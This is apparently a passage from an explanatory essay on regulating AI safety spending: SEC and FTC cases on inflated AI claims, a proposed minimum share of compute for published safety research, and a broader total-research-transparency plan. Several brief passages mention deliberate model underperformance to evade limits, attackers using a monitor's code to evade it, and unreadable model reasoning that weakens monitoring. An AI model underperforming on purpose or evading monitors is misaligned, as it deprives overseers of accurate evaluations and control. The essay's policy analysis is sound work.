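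A pledge about the future is also hard to challenge. A company that promises 20 percent of its compute to safety and later changes its mind has broken a promise, but it has committed fraud only if it never meant to keep that promise. The wording matters too. OpenAI's pledge, for example, covered only the compute it had secured by the time it made the pledge.

Regulators have already punished exaggerated claims about AI, although these cases weren't about safety spending. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, which agreed to pay $225,000. From 2019 to 2023 Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments. It never did, and it had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021. The SEC relied partly on rules for investment advisers that wouldn't apply to most AI developers. Whether Delphia used the data was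 also a much simpler question than a dispute over safety work would raise.

An earlier case, from 2022, was closer to a dispute over labels. An investment adviser owned by the bank BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million to settle SEC charges over funds that took environmental and social factors into account. The adviser had stated or implied that every investment in certain funds had gone through a quality review on those factors, but many had not. The SEC could look for missing reviews without having to decide which companies were good for the environment. An AI developer would be similarly exposed if it claimed that its safety team had approved every project in its safety total and some projects had no approval on file.

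Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes misleading claims to its customers if the claims are likely to affect their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text. A developer that advertised an inflated safety budget to hospitals could face a similar complaint, but the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to affect the hospitals' choice of model.

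Investors who sue a company can also demand its internal documents, including messages about how it chose its safety label, if their case survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed. A judge may keep the most sensitive documents confidential, so the public might learn only what the parties quote in court.

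## Requiring publication instead of judging purpose

Checking a safety label is hard largely because someone has to decide what a piece of research is for. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule meant to avoid that decision. Developers would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would check that a company had published the work, without having to judge whether it had done the work for the sake of safety.

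The group credits Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, with inspiring the idea. He writes online in a personal capacity. The group spent most of a week on its proposals and called them tentative.

### From 5 percent to 25

In the full version, a developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research.

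The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent of compute. Companies would publish the results of every job they ran on this compute. They would also publish the code, apart from exceptions that auditors or regulators had approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A safety researcher who wanted to withhold more would have to ask an outside auditor, case by case. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure companies published any capability progress.

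Regulators would then watch what the research produced and adjust the rules until the research seemed to yield safety progress without too much capability progress. Only then would they raise the minimum towards 25 percent. To track capability, the group suggests an index such as Epoch AI's, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might make its models underperform to avoid stricter limits, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks.

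The starting level may not require much more compute than at least one developer already uses. If Anthropic's figure for one week in July is typical, its safety research takes roughly 4 percent of all its compute. For such a company, the main new burden at first would be publication.

Auditors would still need compute records. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), notes that under such minimums someone has to verify how a company classifies its compute as well as whether it publishes the safety research. Suppose a company reports using 5 million chip-hours for published research, but the experiments in its papers would need only 1 million. A reader of the papers couldn't tell whether the other 4 million went to failed experiments, which the company should also have published, or to a secret training run.

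### How much the published research would speed up capability

The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for published safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. That matches the highest spillover rate in Gan's model. A company that also used its remaining 5 percent for capability research would advance capability as much as if it had used 10 percent.

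In Gan's main scenario, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so doubling the compute less than doubles the pace. A company at full speed in that scenario uses half its compute for capability research. Applying the square-root relationship to the AI Futures Project's compute shares gives these rough speeds.

| What companies do with the 25 percent | Effective share for capability research | Speed compared with full speed |
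|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no spillover | 5% | 32% |
| Safety research with the assumed spillover | 10% | 45% |
| Half safety research, half capability research | 20% | 63% |
| Capability research only | 30% | 77% |

The group offers no evidence for the 5 percent, and the assumption covers only modest spillover. If companies used half of the published compute for capability work, the effective share would be twice what the group assumes. The table also omits the effect of companies reading one another's published capability research, which may let them all progress faster than their own compute would allow.

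Even in the last row, research is slower than at full speed because customers get 70 percent of the compute. The group says the customer minimum would be enough to slow progress at the frontier. The publication rule therefore matters mainly for whether the other 25 percent improves safety at all, which depends on what companies choose to do with it.

### Why a company might publish capability work anyway

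The AI Futures Project argues that publication removes the incentive to cheat, because a company that did capability research on this compute would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors.

This works if the company is free not to spend the compute, but a spending minimum removes that freedom. The following test is not the group's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a block of compute costs $50 million. A capability project that uses it would be worth $100 million to the company if kept secret but only $40 million if published, because rivals could use the method too. A published safety project would be worth $20 million.

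| Use of the compute | Value to the company ($ million) | Value minus cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret capability project | 100 | +50 |
| Published capability project | 40 | −10 |
| Published safety project | 20 | −30 |

Both published projects lose money, so the company would do neither without a minimum. If a minimum forces it to pick one, the capability project loses $20 million less. The compute costs the same for both, so it doesn't affect the choice.

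The $40 million doesn't include the business the company loses when rivals improve. If that loss is more than $20 million, the safety project becomes the better choice. Suppose each rival that adopts the method takes $6 million of the company's business. With three rivals, the loss is $18 million and the capability project is still ahead by $2 million. A fourth rival would raise the loss to $24 million and put the safety project ahead by $4 million.

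Publication would deter market leaders, which have a lot to lose by teaching their rivals, more than companies that are behind. A company that is behind may lose almost nothing by publishing a method that the leaders already use in secret. A company could also choose capability projects that rivals couldn't use even after reading the paper, perhaps because the methods depend on private data or on an architecture the company is allowed to redact.

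Ignoring losses to rivals, an expected fine of more than $20 million would make the safety project the better option. If outsiders caught only half of all violations, the actual fine would have to exceed $40 million. The group expects egregious violations to be easy to notice, since anyone could read the published work. But before fining anyone, a regulator would have to rule that the work wasn't safety research, which is the judgement the proposal tries to avoid. Publication would give the regulator much better evidence, and some cases would be obvious, but research that serves both aims would be as hard to classify as it is now.

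The minimum could still correct a shortage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research probably gets too little money because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. A minimum makes companies pay for work that mostly helps other people, but it doesn't make them choose exploratory research. If a small improvement in refusal training is worth $20 million to a company and a long-shot alignment project is worth $5 million, the company will probably publish the refusal work, even if the alignment project would be worth far more to everyone else.

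### Auditors who estimate the capability gain

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with publication. Companies would have to meet a minimum for safety compute but could keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much each company would gain by building any capability insights from that research into its best models. Regulators would adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

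Suppose a company uses 20 percent of its compute for safety research, and auditors estimate that the insights are worth as much as using another 4 percent of its compute for capability research. The next year their estimate rises to 10 percent, so the regulator halves the safety minimum. Unless the regulator also raises the customer minimum, the company can now openly move 10 percent of its compute into capability research. A company that had filled its safety quota with capability work would therefore be allowed to do more of that work. The same problem could arise under the publication rule if regulators responded to capability gains by lowering the minimum.

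If the research stayed private, safety teams could work on the newest models with the company's real production code, and nobody would have to publish dangerous findings. But auditors would again have to judge purpose. They would also have to forecast an insight's value, which is difficult because an insight may look worthless until somebody combines it with another one two years later. The company's engineers would usually know more about its value than the auditors and would have a reason to play it down. For a new training method, auditors could ask the company to train a small model with and without it and compare the results. This test wouldn't work as well for a theoretical idea.

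In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz found a minimum for safety compute appealing but saw "obvious problems pinning down what that means". He was more interested in another of the group's options, which would require companies to keep their assessed risk below a limit. This would reward safety work only if it reduced the assessed risk, but assessors would have to quantify that risk.

### Objections to a publication rule

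A company might keep its best models out of published research. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies may not want to use frontier code and algorithms in experiments if doing so would leak them. They could study older or smaller models instead, but the findings might not hold for the models that matter most. More generous redactions would help, but they would also let a company keep more of the value of its capability work. In the example, if redactions raised the value of the published capability project from $40 million to $70 million, the company would prefer safety only if losses to rivals exceeded $50 million. Donating the compute would solve this problem only if the nonprofit also got access to the company's newest models.

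Some safety work would be hard to publish. For example, a system that monitors a company's own AI agents reads confidential code. If monitoring didn't qualify, it would have to share the last 5 percent of compute with capability research, and the company might cut it back. The group mentions monitoring as a safety use that can need a lot of compute, but doesn't say which share that compute should come from. One fix would be a separate compute allowance for monitoring, which auditors would check privately.

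Foreign rivals could also read the published work. The group puts the US lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It proposes limiting publication to safety research and letting companies redact sensitive code. If its spillover assumption is right, the capability insights that rivals could read would still be worth as much as 5 percent of each developer's compute. The harm would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal those insights anyway. If Chinese developers used the research to make their models safer, Americans would benefit too.

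Some findings are dangerous to publish. A terrorist could use a study of which prompts get a model to help make a pathogen, and an attacker could use a monitor's code to learn how to evade it. Companies could delay publication until they had fixed the weakness, as security researchers often do with software flaws, or ask auditors to approve a permanent redaction. A company might falsely claim danger to protect a trade secret, but auditors who could see the unredacted work would have a fair chance of noticing.

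Companies may also avoid research that could embarrass them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which covers a broader proposal to publish nearly all AI research, warns of "safety theater", because companies that can't hide the results may stop testing their models for misbehaviour. The narrower rule creates the same temptation. If a safety study is worth $20 million to a company when it finds nothing, but costs $30 million in bad publicity when it finds a serious fault, the company has a reason to publish studies that are unlikely to find anything. Donations to independent nonprofits would help, since a nonprofit doesn't lose customers when it reports a fault.

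Publication also doesn't show that work is additional, meaning that the company wouldn't otherwise have done it. A company that already publishes safety research using 4 percent of its compute could meet a 5 percent minimum by adding one percentage point. A 25 percent minimum would require 21 more points, and at least some of that work would surely be additional. A high minimum can therefore increase total safety work without anyone estimating a baseline for each project. A company could still cut unpublished safety work to make room, or meet the quota with low-value jobs, although outsiders could spot filler more easily if it were published.

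Finally, the government would need the power to impose the rule. The group believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that no existing federal statute explicitly mentions allocating compute, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days.

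Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes, so a voluntary trial is more realistic for now. The group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, partly because the publication rules still need to be worked out in practice.

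### Publishing nearly all AI research

A month before proposing the safety minimum, the AI Futures Project released a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040. It includes "total research transparency", under which companies would immediately publish almost all their AI research, including algorithms, code and experiments. The United States and China would enforce this under an international agreement.

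Model weights, some training data and a few other details would stay secret. Companies would do their research in special data centres that limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, to make the weights harder to steal. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days to send, even if nobody else used the connection. Members of the public could buy compute in the same data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

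Auditors wouldn't need to separate safety research from capability research to decide what a company had to publish. The incentive argument also works better here than under a minimum, because a company could use its compute to serve customers instead of doing research. In the invented example, it would turn down both published projects, since the capability project loses $10 million and the safety project loses $30 million. Total transparency removes one reason to race but doesn't make anyone pay for safety research, so a government that wanted more of it would still need a minimum or a subsidy.

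The transparency plan uses models that reason in a form people can't read as an example of how publishing research would reduce racing between companies. Many researchers would prefer to avoid such models because monitoring a model's written reasoning helps keep it safe. But each company has a reason to explore them in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would gain no lasting advantage from its own.

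Requiring publication would also help outside evaluators. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR described the limits on a recent study of risks at several AI companies. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions, and it couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models. A friend of the evaluator compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any doors that might be unlocked. The evaluator accepts that total transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give up a large part of the US lead over China.

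How much secrecy companies would lose depends on how much they could keep under other arrangements. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. It puts the figure at 47 percent if researchers worked inside secure sites that released only redacted reports, and 14 percent if nobody inside could leave or communicate. The group admits its members aren't security experts. It thinks total transparency would suit an international deal better than a policy the United States adopted alone, so its domestic proposal covers only safety research.

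Publishing details of advanced models was once fairly normal. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's performance. Companies now have much more money at stake, so they would probably resist returning to that practice. The transparency plan predicts opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch.

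*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests the smaller step of requiring a developer to let researchers at rival companies use any model it has started using internally. Building a better AI researcher would then give a company less of an advantage, because its competitors could use the same one. According to the essay, this rule would be much easier to enforce than one requiring companies to publish every discovery, but it would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping companies that had fallen behind. The rule also wouldn't reveal how much any company spent on safety.

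Even complete openness doesn't settle what regulators should do about the research they can see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* favours public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which practices to ban. The plan's creators replied that handling cases one at a time, with everyone able to see the research, would still be a significant improvement. Similarly, the proposal for a safety minimum would have regulators raise the minimum once published research produces safety progress without "too much" capability progress, but it doesn't define "too much".
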